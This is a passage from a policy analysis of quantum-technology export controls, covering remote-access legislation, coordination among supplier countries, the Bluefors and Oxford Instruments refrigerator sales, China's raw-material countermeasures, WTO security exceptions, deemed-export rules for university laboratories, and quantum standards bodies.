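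The rule doesn't apply to quantum computers because it doesn't cover items under entry 4A906. If a quantum computer works alongside advanced graphics chips, only the chips count towards the limit.

Simply adding 4A906 to the rule wouldn't close the quantum loophole. The licence requirement applies when someone exports a chip or transfers it within a foreign country, and BIS says it is aimed at overseas data centres. A quantum computer in New York isn't exported when someone abroad uses it over the internet.

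The limit wouldn't carry over well to quantum computers either. Processing power in ordinary data centres roughly adds up, so four linked centres with 200 H100 chips each can do much the same work as one centre with 800. Ten separate 100-qubit computers can't do the work of a 1,000-qubit computer unless they are connected at the quantum level. A quantum rule would need to limit what a customer can do in a single job, because a limit on total use over a month would mostly catch students who run many small jobs.

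### Bills that could reach quantum computers

Congress has come closer than BIS to controlling remote access to quantum computers. On 9 September 2024, three days after BIS published its quantum rule, the House passed an earlier version of the *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill, which didn't become law, would have let the government control remote use of items on the Commerce Control List. It included "accessing a quantum computer that could enable offensive cyber operations" among its examples of a serious risk.

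The current version, the *Remote Access Security Act*, passed the U.S. House on 12 January 2026. It no longer names any technology, but it could cover more items than the 2024 bill, which was limited to those on the control list. It covers any item under the jurisdiction of the Export Control Reform Act if the Secretary of Commerce determines that its use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. It could therefore reach both listed quantum computers and those classified as EAR99, like IonQ's two machines.

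The bill wouldn't restrict quantum access by itself. The text that the House passed gives BIS the power to prohibit foreign entities from using controlled items remotely without a licence, and requires a finding of risk, although Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) describes the bill as imposing the prohibition itself. Baker McKenzie conclude that the bill may not affect every cloud service. Before issuing a rule, the Secretary would have to tell the relevant committees what risk it addresses, how its method would reduce that risk and what it might cost the economy. Kop wants a similar statement made public for every control, whereas the committees could receive this one in secret.

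Supporters have argued for the bill mainly as a way to close the gap for AI chips. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an advocacy group's endorsement, uses them as its example of technology that adversaries can rent but not buy. The bill has a Senate companion, but the tracking site PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still placed the House version with the Senate Banking Committee in August 2026.

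A newer proposal, the Cloud Security Act, would require less of providers. Two members of the House introduced it on 26 June 2026, and it would let cloud companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Its sponsors also presented it as a measure on AI chips. Voluntary reporting would suit quantum providers fairly well while their machines have little military use, but they would need guidance on what misuse looks like, because they may not recognise a suspicious circuit as they would a stolen credit card.

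## Coordination among supplier countries, retaliation and the effect on suppliers

An American ban on selling refrigerators to Chinese laboratories achieves little if European companies go on selling them. American companies lose the sales and China gets the machines anyway, which is worse for the United States than having no ban. Each supplier government therefore needs some assurance that the others will follow. It also has to expect China to retaliate, and the few companies that make the scarce equipment have to survive the loss of Chinese customers.

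### The American exception for matching controls

The United States rewards countries that adopt similar controls. Under License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC), companies can ship an item without applying for a licence if the destination has equivalent technical controls on that item. The Bureau of Industry and Security publishes a chart of which countries qualify for which items. Alan Estevez, who ran the agency when it wrote the rule, said that aligned controls make it "significantly more difficult for our adversaries" to develop these technologies, according to the American Institute of Physics.

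The latest chart seems to be the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024), dated 2 December 2024:

| Item | Partner countries | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum computers (4A906) | 14 | Australia, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Slovenia, Spain, United Kingdom |
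| Cold CMOS chips (3A901.a); software for making qubit chips (4D906) | 13 | The same, without Spain |
| Refrigerators and powerful coolers (3A904); cryogenic wafer probers (3B904) | 6 | Finland, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, United Kingdom |
| Enriched silicon and germanium (3C907 to 3C909) | 5 | The same six, without Germany |

Agreement was broadest on finished computers, which few companies export, and narrowest on the inputs a rival would need to build its own.

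Japan's absence from the refrigerator row could matter a lot, because entry 3A904 also covers powerful pulse-tube coolers. BIS would almost certainly refuse Cryomech a licence to sell these coolers to China, but Cryomech's Japanese rival Sumitomo could have filled the orders if Japan had no equivalent control. That would help explain how Chinese companies kept building refrigerators after September 2024. But absence from the row doesn't prove that a country has no control, since Canada is missing too and MERICS found the 600-microwatt limit on its list. Japan may also have blocked sales under other rules, or tightened its list since.

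For close allies, the reward for matching American controls is modest. An American company needs a licence to sell a refrigerator to a Japanese laboratory, but officials presume approval, so a place on the chart mainly saves time and paperwork. *Regulatory measures on goods and services in the quantum computing industry* (Alavi and Guryanova, 2025) argues that American licensing has divided the world into four groups, and that only countries with equivalent measures can get American quantum computers. The rules do treat destinations in four ways (no application, presumed approval, case-by-case review and presumed denial), but exporters can still apply for licences to sell to countries that haven't matched the controls.

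Some countries also seem to have adopted controls without getting the reward. South Korea has imposed restrictions similar to the Western ones, according to Nguyen, yet it isn't on the chart.

The exception makes it harder to keep thresholds up to date because it rewards countries for having the same controls as the United States. A partner that raised its refrigerator limit could lose its place on the chart. Huber, who also wrote RUSI's commentary, argues there that alignment is crucial if the controls are to work and to limit the harm to the countries imposing them, but that following American controls closely leaves Britain less freedom to set its own. The partners will probably wait for Washington to change a limit first, and the American quantum entries have barely changed since 2024.

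### The EU's 500 series and the British and Japanese lists

EU members share a dual-use list, which traditionally followed the international regimes, so the deadlock in the Wassenaar Arrangement kept quantum computers off it. Governments that wanted controls had to write their own. France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden did so, according to *EU updates dual-use control list*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. These national lists could differ in wording, legal form and coverage. In principle, a distributor could buy an item in one member state and export it from another that had no matching entry, though EU law gave governments some means of stopping this.

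The Dutch think tank Clingendael studied the problem in April 2024, when several of these national lists were still new. Its report, *Balancing openness, economic security and national security* (2024), draws on interviews and two scenario workshops with Dutch and international experts on export controls and quantum technology. It recommends that the EU countries that hold the technology form coalitions and lead the way to EU-wide controls. It also recommends that the Netherlands invest in officials' expertise, identify Europe's own chokepoints and share risk assessments with partners such as Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India. Interviews and workshops are a good way to find out where practitioners expect trouble, but they can't show how much a gap between two countries' lists helps China, and these workshops took place before there was much experience with quantum controls.

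The EU later did something close to what Clingendael proposed. The European Commission's 2025 update added a "500 series" of items that member states supported but Russia had blocked internationally. Quantum computers became entry 4A506, the counterpart of the American 4A906. The entries took effect in late 2025 and replaced many of the national measures, according to The Quantum Insider's account of the IISS analysis. In September 2026, the Commission added chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing chips to the wider list, according to *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

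The 500 series should make more EU countries eligible for the American exception, at least for the items the series covers. The December 2024 chart, which predates the series, lists only eight of the 27 EU members, even for quantum computers.

A common list settles which items need a licence, but national authorities still decide whether to grant one. If a Chinese university applies through suppliers in two EU member states, one government might approve the sale as physics research while the other refuses it as a military risk. EU law reduces this problem by requiring a member state to consult any other that has refused a sale before approving it. Britain left that system when its post-Brexit transition ended in December 2020.

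Britain wrote its own quantum entries in 2024. One of them, PL9013, covers electronics and related equipment, and *Amendments to the Export Control Order 2008* describes it as banning exports "to any destination" without a licence. According to The Quantum Insider, Britain has since aligned its controls with the EU's new entries. Japan's rules concentrate on quantum computers, cryogenic circuits and enabling technologies, which is consistent with its listing on the American chart for computers and cryogenic circuits.

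### The refrigerators Britain refused to sell

In the best-known failure of coordination, the Beijing Academy of Quantum Information Sciences bought three dilution refrigerators from Finland's Bluefors for 18 million yuan in 2022, after Britain refused Oxford Instruments a licence for similar equipment, according to MERICS. The IISS analysis gives much the same account, but the two may not be independent, because MERICS took its account from a newsletter called *The Quantum Observer*.

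After Oxford Instruments complained that it was losing "hard-won export business to foreign competitors", the chair of the House of Commons business committee wrote to the British trade secretary (Jones, 2021, *Export Licensing*). The company said that its licence refusals had risen to £6.7 million in the 2020–21 financial year, from what was probably £2.6 million in 2018–19 (the letter misprints the earlier figure). The trade secretary confirmed in reply that Britain had refused the company licences for China in 2020, because of a threat to British security or the risk of diversion to weapons of mass destruction (Trevelyan, 2021).

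Neither letter names a buyer or a product, so they make the story plausible but don't prove it. At 2022 exchange rates, the Bluefors order was worth about £2.2 million, equal to a third of the value of the refusals that Oxford Instruments reported for 2020–21. Losing one large order this way would therefore have been serious for the company.

Oxford Instruments was still seeking sales in China in late 2021. Fudan University's *复旦大学稀释制冷机采购中标公告* (2021), a tender notice, records that the Shanghai university chose one of the company's refrigerators that December, for 4.9 million yuan. Winning a tender doesn't guarantee an export licence, but the award suggests that both sides thought a sale was still possible.

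Neither Britain nor Finland had a quantum entry on its control list in 2022, so different lists probably don't explain what happened. British officials must have relied on an older control or on their concerns about the buyer. Finnish officials may have judged the same buyer differently, or may have had no legal reason to examine the sale. Cho and Shagina say that harmonised European rules now make such inconsistencies less likely. That is fair where EU rules apply, but EU law does not require a Finnish official considering such an order today to ask why Britain refused it.

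Accounts also differ on when Finland closed the gap. MERICS wrote in December 2024 that the Finnish list wasn't final and that Bluefors could in principle still export to China, although MERICS found no evidence of sales continuing into 2024. But BIS had already added Finland to the refrigerator row of its chart on 17 September, and it should have done so only if Finland had equivalent controls. Nguyen also counts Finland among the countries that had adopted quantum controls by October. MERICS was probably out of date on this point.

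The academy is now also harder to supply from the United States. It was among the institutes affected when the Commerce Department extended the Entity List in May 2024, according to The Quantum Insider's *Chinese Physicists Say U.S. Trade Restrictions Pose Major Challenge to Quantum Research* (2024).

### How China can answer

China has its own controls on quantum know-how. Its catalogue of restricted technologies, which need government approval for export, has included quantum encryption since 2020 and also covers cooling technology for temperatures below 6 kelvin, according to MERICS.

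China's cooling entry is poorly targeted because its limit is based only on temperature, so it also covers technology for cooled telescopes, hospital scanners and ordinary physics experiments. American officials instead chose a limit on cooling power, which leaves smaller refrigerators free to trade. For now, China's entry hardly hurts Western quantum companies. MERICS found that European ones buy almost all their equipment and materials from like-minded countries. China would gain more leverage if its component makers won foreign customers, and RUSI expects fierce competition at home to push them abroad.

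Raw materials give China more power. It is the dominant producer of gallium and germanium, and in August 2023 it began requiring licences to export them. It banned their export to the United States in December 2024. In November 2025 it suspended the ban until 27 November 2026 but kept the licence requirement. Quantum engineers use gallium in the semiconductor lasers that control atoms, and germanium in the layered wafers for some spin qubits.

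Quantum laboratories need very little of either metal. A one-micrometre layer of pure germanium across a 300 mm wafer weighs less than 0.4 grams, so a thousand such layers would weigh less than 400 grams. The process wastes some material, but even several kilograms would be easy to store. MERICS thinks that European demand for critical quantum materials is still small enough for stockpiles to cover it. Makers of ordinary chips, optical fibre and infrared cameras can't protect themselves so easily, and they would bear most of the cost of a Chinese ban.

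The holmium and gadolinium in refrigerator coolers are a more specific weakness, because Japanese companies make the heat-storing compounds that contain them, but much of the metal comes from China. China put gadolinium under export licensing in April 2025. It announced the same for holmium that October, then suspended the rule until 10 November 2026. MERICS counts holmium copper among China's strengths, although CNAS found that Toshiba makes nearly all of it. If Japan withheld these compounds, China would already have the legal means to withhold the metals.

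Alavi and Guryanova present China's controls on raw materials as a response to its poor treatment under American licensing, but chip controls fit the timing better. The gallium and germanium requirement came more than a year before the American quantum rule, soon after the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to restrict chipmaking tools. The later ban came one day after the United States tightened its chip controls. China may have reacted to American policy as a whole. If so, narrowing the quantum controls would do little to prevent retaliation, though it would still leave governments with fewer of them to defend when they negotiate over metals.

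### Keeping the suppliers in business

A chokepoint disappears if the company behind it closes or drops the product. Makers of specialised equipment are vulnerable because they have to pay for engineers, test facilities and service staff however many machines they sell. A hypothetical refrigerator maker with £60 million in annual sales spends 45 per cent of that on parts and other variable costs and £30 million on fixed costs, leaving a profit of £3 million. If it loses £6.7 million in sales, the value of Oxford Instruments' refusals in 2020–21, it saves only about £3 million in variable costs and makes a loss of £0.7 million.

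Companies can also lose sales that officials would have approved if the decision takes too long. A laboratory with a grant to spend by the end of the year may choose a supplier that can promise a delivery date. The British trade association GAMBICA, whose members make scientific instruments, complained of delays and "a marked increase in refusals", according to Chromatography Today. Trade associations had already told a parliamentary inquiry that the licensing unit's performance had fallen sharply since 2018.

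Speaking for the government, Trevelyan said the licensing unit aimed to decide 70 per cent of applications within four working weeks and 99 per cent within twelve, and had issued 947 dual-use licences for China in 2020, worth £1.6 billion. The refusals that Oxford Instruments reported for 2020–21 come to about 0.4 per cent of that sum. A licensing system can be generous overall and still hurt one company badly if the refusals fall mostly on its products. Trevelyan did not say how often the unit met its targets, and conceded that some of Oxford Instruments' applications were among the more difficult.

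European companies still lack good evidence on licensing delays. In October 2026 the European Quantum Industry Consortium (QuIC), a trade association, asked for faster licensing under the EU's quantum controls and for South Korea to be added to EU001, a standing authorisation that lets companies send most dual-use items to a few close partners without individual licences. But *Quantum Export Controls* (Ivezic, 2026) notes that QuIC's paper has no data on how long licences take. Without such data, nobody can tell whether a typical quantum exporter waits three weeks or nine months. National authorities could settle this by publishing the median waiting time for each 500-series entry and destination.

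The request about South Korea doesn't depend on that evidence. If Nguyen is right that South Korea has adopted similar controls, European companies are applying for individual licences to supply a country that could help enforce the controls.

Oxford Instruments has sold its dilution refrigerator business, Oxford NanoScience, to the American company Quantum Design. The price was £60 million, about one year of the business's revenue, according to Magnetics Magazine's *Quantum Design Acquires Oxford NanoScience Joining Two Leading Cryogenic Companies*. Richard Tyson, Oxford Instruments' chief executive, said the sale would help the company reach its profit-margin targets and focus on materials analysis, semiconductors and healthcare. Export controls may have made the business less attractive, but Tyson's reasons could explain the sale without them.

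The British government treated the sale as a security matter and approved it on conditions set out in *Acquisition of 100% of shareholding in Oxford Nanoscience Limited* (2025). The companies must keep the capability to develop and produce dilution refrigerators for quantum technology in Britain, and continue to supply and service them for government projects, subject to funding on reasonable commercial terms. These conditions protect Britain's own access to refrigerators, but they don't guarantee the company enough customers to remain one of the world's leading makers. Britain needs the company to keep that position if it wants to deny refrigerators to others.

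Cho and Shagina think governments should now worry more about sustaining their own suppliers than about choosing what to deny. In their words, the decisive question is "which nodes of one's own ecosystem to sustain". As The Quantum Insider summarises the argument, a supplier gives its government leverage only while it is commercially viable, and lost markets or uncertainty over licences could gradually erode that leverage.

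They are right that leverage depends on the supplier's survival, but a government still has to choose its controls well, because each badly chosen control takes customers away from a supplier that the government then has to support. For example, if Chinese laboratories can already buy a comparable refrigerator at home, a European government could raise the limit and let its own supplier compete for those orders, which would help the supplier without public spending.

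Governments have offered a good deal of public money, much of it for other purposes:

| Government | Funding | Relevance to equipment suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $2 billion in proposed minority investments in nine quantum companies (May 2026) | Much of it would expand the production of quantum chips |
| United Kingdom | £2.5 billion National Quantum Strategy | Announced in 2023, before Britain's quantum controls |
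| European Union | €1 billion Quantum Technologies Flagship | A research programme that began in 2018 |

The British and European programmes started before the controls existed, so they can't be compensation for them. But PostQuantum's estimate of the refrigerator market suggests that replacing the lost sales might not cost much. If we assume, for illustration, that Chinese customers would otherwise have bought a fifth of the machines, suppliers would lose a combined $40 million to $64 million a year. Governments could replace much of that by ordering refrigerators for their own laboratories, which would also give the makers experience with demanding users.

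The proposed EU Quantum Act uses public purchasing in a less cooperative way. It would exclude companies not under EU control from public quantum contracts and leave research funding to the next EU budget, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *What the EU Quantum Act changes for quantum companies?*. On that description, a British refrigerator maker with an American parent would lose access to public customers in the EU. Supplier governments would then ask each other's companies to give up sales in China while closing their own public markets to them. Stanciuc (2026) also reports, in *Quantum leaders back EU’s Quantum Act but flag gaps at Dublin conference*, that Europe's quantum community backed the act at the conference but pointed to gaps in materials and components.

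### Does trade law allow controls on future military uses?

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the World Trade Organization's treaty on goods, forbids most export restrictions other than taxes and duties. A government that uses export licensing to keep quantum equipment from a rival therefore needs an exception. Article XXI lets it take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action concerns nuclear materials, concerns trade in arms or other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment, or is taken during a war or another emergency in international relations.

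A refrigerator exported to a university doesn't fit neatly into any of the treaty's security exceptions. The buyer isn't a military establishment, and the feared use, breaking codes, needs a machine that doesn't exist yet. The legal scholars Svetlicinii and Su nevertheless argue that the exceptions cover a technology's potential military uses, according to The Regulatory Review. They have a reasonable case, because the treaty's wording includes "directly or indirectly" and China's policy of civil-military fusion makes it plausible that equipment in a civilian laboratory will eventually serve the armed forces. The counter-argument is that almost any advanced technology might someday help an army, so an exception for potential uses could leave little of the rule in force.

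WTO panels have given governments some, but not unlimited, freedom here. In 2019, a panel ruling on a dispute between Russia and Ukraine held that judges may check whether one of the three situations exists, and that the government must act in good faith. It counted a latent armed conflict, or heightened tension or crisis, as an emergency. The United States rejects such review and maintains that each country can judge its own security interests.

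A narrow control would be easier to defend before such a panel. A government could answer a challenge to its good faith by naming the capability it fears and explaining how the item contributes to it, and Kop's LSI test would require it to write that answer down in advance. BIS would have a harder time because it named no such capability in 2024.

In practice, the supplier countries face little risk of a binding ruling against them. The WTO's appeals body has not had enough members to hear cases since December 2019, so a losing government can block a ruling by appealing. Alavi and Guryanova argue that trade law on export restrictions is under-developed, which lets states impose them quickly and with little consequence.

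China also has reasons not to press for a strict reading of the security exception. It used to defend its controls on raw materials under Article XX as conservation of exhaustible natural resources, but the WTO rejected that defence for rare earths in 2014. According to Alavi and Guryanova, the latest version of Chinese trade law also cites national security. If China persuaded a panel that the security exception doesn't cover possible future uses, it would weaken the legal basis for its own restrictions on quantum encryption and cooling technology.

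## Costs to research collaboration and standards work

Export controls can stop a university from hiring a student or collaborating on a paper, and these losses are much harder to quantify than a refrigerator maker's lost sales. Narrow controls are meant to limit both kinds of loss. How well they protect research depends less on the length of the control list than on who is allowed to learn how to make the items on it.

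### What the rules mean for a university laboratory

A deemed export counts as an export to the recipient's own country. Three provisions largely prevent this rule from keeping Chinese citizens out of much of the work on advanced hardware. Without them, even a short list of controlled items would have that effect. A laboratory in Boston would need a licence before showing a Chinese doctoral student the unpublished recipe for a listed chip, and officials would probably apply the same presumption of denial as for a shipment to China.

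The fundamental research exclusion, set out in BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, keeps know-how from such research outside the regulations if the researchers intend to publish it. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the intention is enough even if no journal accepts the paper, and a large part of academic research qualifies. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, tells its staff that the exclusion doesn't apply if they let a sponsor approve publications or restrict who can join the team by citizenship. A university that keeps Chinese students off a project at a sponsor's request may therefore bring the project under export controls.

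The exclusion covers the results of research but not all of its inputs. If a company lends a laboratory its unpublished recipe so that students can make qubits for an experiment, the recipe stays controlled. The exclusion also doesn't cover equipment, so a laboratory that wants to send a powerful refrigerator to a partner abroad faces the same rules as a manufacturer.

Under the second provision, BIS allowed foreign employees and contractors who already had access to the listed know-how on 6 September 2024 to keep that access and to see later versions. The provision does not cover people who join a laboratory later, such as new students.

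New arrivals depend on the third provision, a general licence that laboratories can use without applying. According to CustomsMobile's *General Orders*, a copy of the regulations from May 2026, it allows laboratories to release quantum know-how to nationals of countries in groups D:1 and D:5, which include China, Russia and Iran. BIS exempted nationals of other countries from the licence requirement. Nationality here means a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so a researcher born in Shanghai who later became Canadian counts as Canadian.

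Academic visits can still run into restrictions, because the general licence doesn't override the Entity List when a listed institution is a party to the transaction. A visiting scholar still employed by the University of Science and Technology of China might therefore be unable to receive know-how that a Chinese student with no such tie could receive. Zhang (2024), in *US Puts Export Controls on Quantum Computers*, reports that the general licence also excludes people who work for companies headquartered in the restricted countries. The regulation does contain such a limit, but it seems to apply only to the part of the licence that covers advanced transistors.

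The table shows how the rules work together:

| What happens | Treatment |
|---|---|
| A Chinese student in Boston measures a new qubit and intends to publish the results | Outside the regulations |
| The student operates a refrigerator above the 600-microwatt limit | No licence, because the quantum entries cover know-how for making it but not for running it |
| The student receives a company's unpublished recipe for a listed chip | Allowed under the general licence, with an annual report |
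| A German student receives the same recipe | No licence and no report |
| The Chinese student emails the recipe to a former classmate in Hefei | Licence needed, presumption of denial |

eCFR's *Reporting on quantum deemed exports and deemed reexports* requires the laboratory's annual report to describe the know-how shared, the item it is for, and the recipient, including the personal details a licence application would need. The report for each calendar year is due by 1 February. When someone who had access leaves, the laboratory has 30 days to tell BIS and must say, if it knows, whether the person is moving to a job in a restricted country. BIS can also start requiring a licence for an individual whose access looks dangerous.

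BIS explained this leniency by writing that requiring individual licences would be "devastating" to progress in the field, because quantum specialists are scarce worldwide and the United States doesn't train enough of its own. So BIS limited the harm to research mainly through its general licence for people. If it withdrew that licence, controls on the same short list of items could damage American laboratories almost as much as controls on a long one.

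### What universities and companies told BIS

BIS didn't promise to keep the general licence. In the 2024 rule it asked what would happen without it:

- how many people would need licences, what share of the workforce they were and which countries they came from
- how many extra staff employers would need to handle the paperwork
- whether companies would hire differently or put new laboratories and factories elsewhere
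- whether respondents made the listed items or only used them
- whether the rule would affect basic research, including work intended for open publication

It also invited ideas for protecting national security without requiring licences.

In its *Response to Interim Final Rule* (2024), COGR, an association of more than 220 American research universities, medical centres and institutes, thanks BIS for limiting the burden and asks it to preserve the fundamental research exclusion. COGR worries that a special licensing policy for quantum know-how would "unnecessarily muddy" the process universities already follow. The complaint about complexity is fair, but COGR gives no numbers. A detailed answer, with estimates of how many students or projects a licence requirement would affect, would have helped greatly in measuring the burden of a stricter policy.

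The Quantum Economic Development Consortium (QED-C), an American industry group, also responded. *Commerce Control List*, QED-C's public summary of its letter, lists the topics covered: the effect of removing the general licence, other ways to address security concerns, the exception for partner countries, and the clarity of the new entries. The summary doesn't give the consortium's position on any of them.

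The reactions that Zhang collected for the American Institute of Physics, a federation of scientific societies, were mostly favourable. Kate Timmerman, who runs the Chicago Quantum Exchange, thought BIS had deliberately avoided hindering research, including international projects. Carl Williams, a consultant who used to work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), called the rule good news compared with what could have happened. But he called it "a heavy lift" for small companies, which would have to pay lawyers to learn the reporting rules.

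Kevin Wolf, a former senior BIS official, told Zhang that the agency was gathering information to decide in "a year or something" whether to change the policy. BIS doesn't appear to have changed it. The general licence was still in the regulations in May 2026, and the reporting rule was still there in June. By then BIS should have received three rounds of reports, in November 2024, February 2025 and February 2026. It probably knows better than anyone how many Chinese and Russian nationals work with this know-how, and it could publish the totals without naming anybody.

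### What the numbers can show

Williams's point about small companies weakens the claim that narrow controls are cheap. Suppose legal advice, training and record-keeping cost an organisation $60,000 a year. That is $3,000 per employee for a start-up of 20 people and $30 per employee for a company of 2,000. Halving the control list would save the start-up little if it still handled one listed item, because it would need nearly the same advice and training.

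Workforce figures show how many people a stricter rule could affect. BIS says that more than half of quantum-related degrees in the United States go to temporary residents. Williams told Zhang that about half of the technical workforce is foreign and that the largest group comes from China. Neither number measures harm from the existing controls. Both include people who wouldn't need a licence, such as Germans and Indians, so the share from restricted countries must be smaller.

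Joint papers are a more direct measure of collaboration, but trends in them are easy to misread. Suppose Chinese scientists publish 1,000 quantum papers one year, 200 of them with American co-authors, and a few years later publish 2,000, again with 200 joint ones. The share with American co-authors has fallen from 20 to 10 per cent, although the number of joint papers is the same. An experiment can also take two years to reach a journal, so many papers from 2025 describe work that began before the American rule.

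Other policies have also discouraged collaboration. Joint papers by American and Chinese scientists across all fields began to fall around 2020, when the pandemic stopped travel and the Justice Department was running its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage in which it prosecuted several academics. The United States also barred some Chinese graduate students with ties to military-linked institutions in 2020. More recently, applicants for American research grants have had to declare that they don't belong to certain foreign talent programmes. BIS wrote that uncertainty about immigration was one reason quantum jobs outside the United States had become more attractive.

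Universities have also faced several export rules at once. COGR, AAU and APLU, three associations of universities and research institutions, commented jointly on the Affiliates Rule, which would require their members to check who owns a foreign partner. In *UC Comments in Response to 2024-16496 (89 FR 60985)*, the University of California supports a proposed rule on military and intelligence users but asks for exclusions for routine academic work. If a university dropped a Chinese partner in late 2025, any of these rules could have been the reason.

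Europe needs separate figures because EU law generally doesn't treat showing a recipe to a foreign student inside the EU as an export. Member states use other rules to control access. France, for example, has had a policy for protecting sensitive research since 2012. Walker-Munro (2025), in *Moving beyond "dual use"*, reports that the Dutch government has proposed screening every foreign-born researcher who works on sensitive technologies, including quantum. A fall in joint papers between Dutch and Chinese laboratories might therefore be due much more to screening researchers than to export controls on refrigerators.

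Researchers could separate these effects by comparing types of quantum hardware. Visa rules and grant conditions affect a group working on neutral atoms as much as one working on superconducting circuits, but the 2024 control list covers much more of what the superconducting group uses. If joint papers fell equally for both, the item controls probably had little effect. A survey could also capture projects that never produced a paper, though scientists who dislike export controls may blame the controls for projects that failed for other reasons.

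### What laboratories might give away

The general licence has a serious security weakness. It lets a Chinese engineer spend five years learning a listed recipe in a Boston laboratory and then go home, although emailing the same recipe to the engineer in Hefei would require a licence. Teaching it to colleagues there would generally break American law, but BIS would be unlikely to find out. BIS may not even be told that someone has left the job until 30 days after their last day. If quantum controls mainly regulate knowledge, as Nguyen argues, the general licence is a very large exception.

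The best-known transfer of quantum expertise to China was lawful. The physicist Jian-Wei Pan earned a doctorate in Vienna, led a group in Heidelberg, and then built a leading quantum programme at the University of Science and Technology of China. Europe benefited from his research while he worked there. Export controls on refrigerators or chips would not have prevented this transfer.

There is less public evidence of unlawful transfers. Walker-Munro mentions the alleged theft of research on metamaterials (structures that bend light or radio waves in unusual ways) from a Duke University laboratory in 2009. American prosecutors never charged the doctoral student involved, Ruopeng Liu. The work didn't concern quantum computers, and if the laboratory intended to publish it, export law probably didn't restrict it. But the public record is probably incomplete because, as Walker-Munro points out,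 governments classify many incidents and universities keep others quiet to protect their reputations.

Requiring a licence for each person would stop some transfers, but it would also turn away people the United States wants to keep. If, for example, 100 Chinese students would learn listed know-how and 75 of them would stay to work in America, refusing all 100 would prevent 25 from taking the knowledge home, but American laboratories would lose 75 engineers. Some of the students would then learn similar skills in Europe or China. A government might still accept that loss to protect a process that only a few laboratories in the world have mastered, but not to protect skills that any good doctoral programme teaches.

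BIS could therefore vary its controls by layer for people as well as goods. It could keep the general licence for most quantum know-how and require individual licences for a short list of fabrication processes that are hard to learn and important for large machines. The annual reports would help it choose those processes, because they describe what laboratories have released. But a company might stop sharing the listed processes with universities altogether rather than wait for licences.

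### Walker-Munro's case against "dual use"

Walker-Munro, an Australian legal scholar, thinks that "dual use" is the wrong starting point for deciding which research to protect. Every branch of quantum technology has some possible military, intelligence or police use, so the label can't help a university decide which projects are dangerous. Countries also define the term differently, and several important security measures don't use it. The Entity List restricts exports by recipient, American grant rules address researchers' foreign ties, and Australia and Britain keep registers of research agreements with foreign partners.

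Walker-Munro makes three proposals but doesn't claim to offer a full replacement. One is to assess risk with Vaynman and Volpe's framework, which Kop also uses. Quantum computers have military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart, but neither armed forces nor industry relies on them much yet. Walker-Munro infers that governments should monitor them closely, keep them out of military systems where possible, and let scientists publish and collaborate more or less freely.

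This provides an answer for a technology for which Kop offered no clear tool. It also closely resembles the general licence, which permits access in return for reports. But the answer might not last, because if armed forces come to rely on quantum computers, the technology will move into the part of the framework where agreements between rivals are hardest to reach, and free publication will be harder to defend.

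A second proposal is to add options between banning research and allowing it, such as extra oversight or conditions. Walker-Munro favors the German model, in which university committees review the ethics of security-relevant research. They can treat work as being of particular concern if someone could misuse it immediately or if the possible damage is large. A paper on making cleaner niobium films would probably pass easily. A complete circuit for breaking elliptic-curve encryption would be harder to judge, because the damage could be enormous but nobody has a machine that can run it.

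Such committees understand the science better than most licensing officers. But academics may be reluctant to block a colleague's career-making paper, and a committee in one country can't stop a group elsewhere from publishing the same result. Walker-Munro concedes nobody has yet studied whether the model would work outside Germany.

The argument is more convincing against the label "dual-use" than against export controls. Under BIS's quantum entries, a laboratory checks its refrigerator's temperature and cooling power against set limits, and doesn't have to decide whether the refrigerator is dual-use. Walker-Munro also calls the existing limits arbitrary or ill-suited. That is true of some of them, but governments could choose better ones.

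Nielsen and Christensen (2026), in *Communicating dual-use quantum technologies across science, politics, the military, and business*, treat "dual use" as a way of talking about uncertainty and responsibility, not as a property of the technology. By contrast, the EU report *Making the most of EU research and innovation investments* recommends that "dual use by design" guide European research. If the EU follows that advice, many more laboratories will describe their work as dual-use, and the label will be even less useful for identifying the dangerous work.

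Walker-Munro's remaining proposal is to give international standards bodies a bigger role. They could set minimum norms, which research funders would then encourage. Walker-Munro admits that these bodies can't punish anyone and that governments use them to promote national interests. Both problems already affect technical standards for quantum technology.

### What engineers are standardising

A technical standard is an agreed document that tells engineers what a word means, how to measure something, or how two products should fit together. Several organisations are working on quantum standards:

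| Subject | What a standard settles | Examples of bodies involved |
|---|---|---|
| Terminology | What counts as a qubit, a gate or an error | ISO and IEC, whose quantum computing vocabulary came out in 2024 |
| Benchmarks | How to measure and report a machine's performance | The engineering association IEEE; ISO and IEC |
| Interfaces | How cooling, control electronics, processor and software fit together | The European bodies CEN and CENELEC; ISO and IEC |
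| Secure communication | Which encryption methods and quantum links to use | NIST; Europe's ETSI; the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) |

In 2024, ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, set up JTC 3, a joint committee on quantum technologies. Countries take part through their national standards bodies, including China's, so an American expert may have to work on a draft with people from institutes that the United States tries to keep from getting quantum equipment.

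Some of the clearest disputes so far have been over quantum communication. Krelina points to arguments in ISO and the ITU over quantum key distribution, which uses quantum states to reveal whether someone has intercepted an encryption key. Ferrazzini (2025), in *Quantum, Diplomacy, and Geopolitics*, reports that China is building quantum key distribution networks for its government and banks and is working with Russia on them. The United States has put more effort into post-quantum encryption, for which NIST launched an international competition in 2016. If a country's preferred method becomes the standard, its companies get an early lead. Ferrazzini recommends that Europe combine competition with selective cooperation. Ferrazzini also sits on ETSI's board and runs a consultancy that advises on quantum standards, and so has some interest in governments taking the subject seriously.

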